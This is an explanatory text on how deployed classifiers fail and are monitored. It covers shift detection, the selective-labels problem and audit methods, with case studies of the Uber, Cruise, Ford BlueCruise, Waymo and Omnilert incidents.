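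How well an alarm level works depends on the data used to set it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor on four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The monitor compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference, and it detected 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced, with an average delay of about 40 steps. On mixed real traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. The same factor would give the clinic a false flip-rate alarm about every two years instead of every ten. The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because most of the changes replaced harmless text with harmful text, and the test did not measure whether accuracy had fallen.

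### When the act hides the outcome

Staff eventually want to know whether the classifier's answers were right, but an irreversible act often makes it impossible to find out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

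Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. An earlier decision determines which outcomes become known, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning. Verification bias, a closely related problem in medicine, arises when only some patients receive the test that establishes whether they have the disease. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983.

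Suppose that, in the bell-curve example with exact readings, a hospital gives the definitive test to everyone the classifier calls ill but to only 10% of the others. Among 1,000 ill patients, the classifier finds 841 and misses 159. The hospital tests all 841 but only about 16 of those missed, so in its records the classifier appears to find 98% of ill patients when it actually finds 84%. The bias is reversed for healthy patients: the classifier correctly clears 84% of them but appears to clear only 35%, because the hospital rarely tests patients the classifier has cleared.

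Retraining on such records can make the classifier worse. Suppose surgeons operate on everyone with a reading above 1, and the operation destroys the evidence of whether the patient was ill. The hospital then has labels only for patients below 1. It retrains the simple program from the first section, which puts the boundary halfway between the two groups' averages, on these patients alone. The new boundary is at 0.09. After another round of operations and retraining, it is at -0.51:

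| Round | Boundary | Healthy patients who get the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 16% |
| After one retraining | 0.09 | 46% |
| After two retrainings | -0.51 | 70% |

Retraining on these records never corrects the error, because every unnecessary operation removes a healthy patient from the next training set. A similar failure can occur when an organisation, such as a lender, sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining on those people alone can end arbitrarily far from the stable model that retraining on everybody would reach, even if the model's decisions have no effect on how people behave.

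The result depends on the learning method. With enough data, logistic regression would keep the boundary at 1, because the posterior at each reading below 1 is the same in the selected sample as in the whole population. But it would have to extrapolate to every patient above 1, where the hospital no longer has labels.

That protection disappears if doctors use information the model lacks. At a reading of 1.8, 83% of patients are ill. Suppose a scan leads doctors to operate on half of those ill patients and none of the healthy ones. Only 71% of the remaining patients, whose outcomes become known, are ill, so a model trained on them underestimates the risk. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that hidden labels can look like a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome. Staff could therefore mistake a new referral habit for a change in the disease.

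### Recovering the missing outcomes

A random audit removes the bias if the hospital knows each patient's chance of selection. In the verification example, each tested patient whom the classifier had labeled healthy stands for ten such patients. Counting each of them ten times raises the estimate of missed cases from 16 to about 160 and brings the estimated share of ill patients the classifier finds back to 84%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. These weights are wrong if doctors instead choose the patients who worry them.

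Auditing is harder when acting on the classifier's decision destroys the evidence, as an operation can. The best solution is to run an independent reference test, such as a tissue sample, before the operation on a random selection of the patients the classifier would send for it. If no such test exists, the only direct way to learn the outcome is to withhold the operation from some patients at random. The harm from this depends heavily on which patients the hospital includes. With the harms assigned in the previous section, the threshold for operating is a reading of 2.47. Leaving a patient untreated adds an expected 0.22 units of harm at a reading of 2.6 and 0.64 at a reading of 3, where one unit is the harm of leaving one ill patient untreated. Randomising close to the threshold is therefore much less harmful, but it doesn't detect errors that the classifier makes with great confidence.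 It also requires the patients' informed consent.

Differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions this evaluation strategy. If some judges release more defendants than others, and cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the lenient judges' cases show what happens after release to people whom stricter judges would have detained. The method can't show what would happen to people whom every judge detains.

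The same paper deals with predicting recovery after brain injury, where the problem is especially serious. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. The paper separates patients whose outcome is certain from the rest. For the rest, it compares the model's predictions with experts' judgements of what would have happened under continued treatment. This is better than counting every death as a correct prediction, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw life support.

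In shadow running, a new model processes live cases without affecting any decision. This is a safe way to measure how often its answers flip on real inputs and how often they differ from those of the model in use. However, the old decisions still determine which outcomes become known, so shadow running does not solve the selective-labels problem unless the hospital combines it with random audits.

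### Tempe, 2018: changing classes and discarded history

Accident investigators can sometimes recover what a system calculated from moment to moment. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark but lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's successive classifications of her:

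| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

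The flips were only part of the cause of the crash. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It therefore could not detect that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds. The software also was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

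The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The cause of the changes in class is less certain. The car reported no sensor failure. Class overlap is a plausible explanation, since a person pushing a bicycle at night shares features with more than one class. However, the NTSB does not distinguish overlap from measurement noise or from gaps in what the software had learned. The evidence for a design failure is much stronger. The unstable class would have mattered far less if the software had kept the object's earlier positions, a change Uber made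 after the crash.

Uber could also have used the changes of class as a warning. The third came about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 72 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. A rule to slow down after three changes might make the car brake for many harmless objects, but Uber could have measured how often, because its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

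Other protections failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

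### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong type of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it moved off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

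The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that after she fell, most of her body except her legs was outside the view of the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car also miscalculated its own position and failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

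The missing view is a measurement problem, but it differs from random noise because reading the same sensor again would not have shown the rest of her body. These accounts don't show that the software's score was close to a decision boundary, so the case is weak evidence about borderline answers.

The Cruise accident is much better evidence about acting on an uncertain classification. Staying still would have left every other action available, whereas pulling over after a frontal collision could cause new injuries. The software pulled the car over on the basis of one classification. Cruise recalled the software in 950 systems and wrote that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

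### Philadelphia and Austin: sensors that disagree and a person who answers

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at night. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Two people died in the Philadelphia crash. The car's camera system detected no threat. The system that combines radar and camera data detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to trigger a request for emergency braking.

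The NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar alone. Radar often picks up bridges and other fixed objects, so manufacturers may delay braking, or rule it out, when only the radar reports a stationary object. The sensor disagreement is evidence of a measurement problem, but it came too late to explain the deaths. Even full braking for 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed of 71 mph by only about 9 mph. The more important failure was that neither system detected the vehicle earlier.

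The driver was also impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB concluded that at the speed limit, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The car in the other crash, in San Antonio, recorded less data, so that case adds little about sensor disagreement.

In a 2026 case in Austin, Texas, a person gave a driverless car the wrong answer. On 12 January, the Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan. According to the NTSB, which is still investigating, the assistant replied "No", and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The published facts do not show whether noise or overlap made the car's classifier uncertain.

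### Baltimore County, 2025: a cancelled alarm

On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of chips. A system called Omnilert, which searches school camera images for weapons, had flagged him. The minute-by-minute record in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the classifier's mistake was only the beginning:

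| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Safety staff review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The state's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip, The Banner reported. A company spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general's explanation suggests class overlap, because a hand can look much the same whether it holds a gun or a snack. The company's explanation points more towards measurement noise. The published findings do not show how much each contributed.

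The procedure had corrected the error before anyone called the police. Fifteen people received the alert, including the principal, who opened the video from a text message and did not notice the cancellation until later. The inspector general found that zooming in on the image could make a user miss the cancellation message. The investigation recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

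Thousands of alerts had gone out since 2023, and fewer than 1% required calling the police. An alert by itself was therefore very weak evidence of a weapon, and a person needed to review and confirm it before anyone responded with drawn guns. The figure doesn't measure missed weapons. Staff review the images that the software flags, so a gun it overlooks can remain unknown, which is another case of the selective-labels problem.

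### From single accidents to rates

Each of these investigations shows how a classifier's error led to harm, and developers can test whether their own system has the same weakness. They can't tell from a collection of accidents how often that weakness causes harm, because it leaves out the unstable decisions that caused no harm and the accidents nobody reported.

A manufacturer may not learn of a crash for weeks. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum after nearly two weeks, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after about a month. The NTSB therefore considers the federal data on such crashes probably incomplete. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that differences in reporting rules and practices also make it hard to compare the crash rates of highly automated vehicles with those of human drivers.

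Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that its fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests can hardly narrow that range. To be 95% confident that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without one, and any change to the software during those miles could alter the rate.
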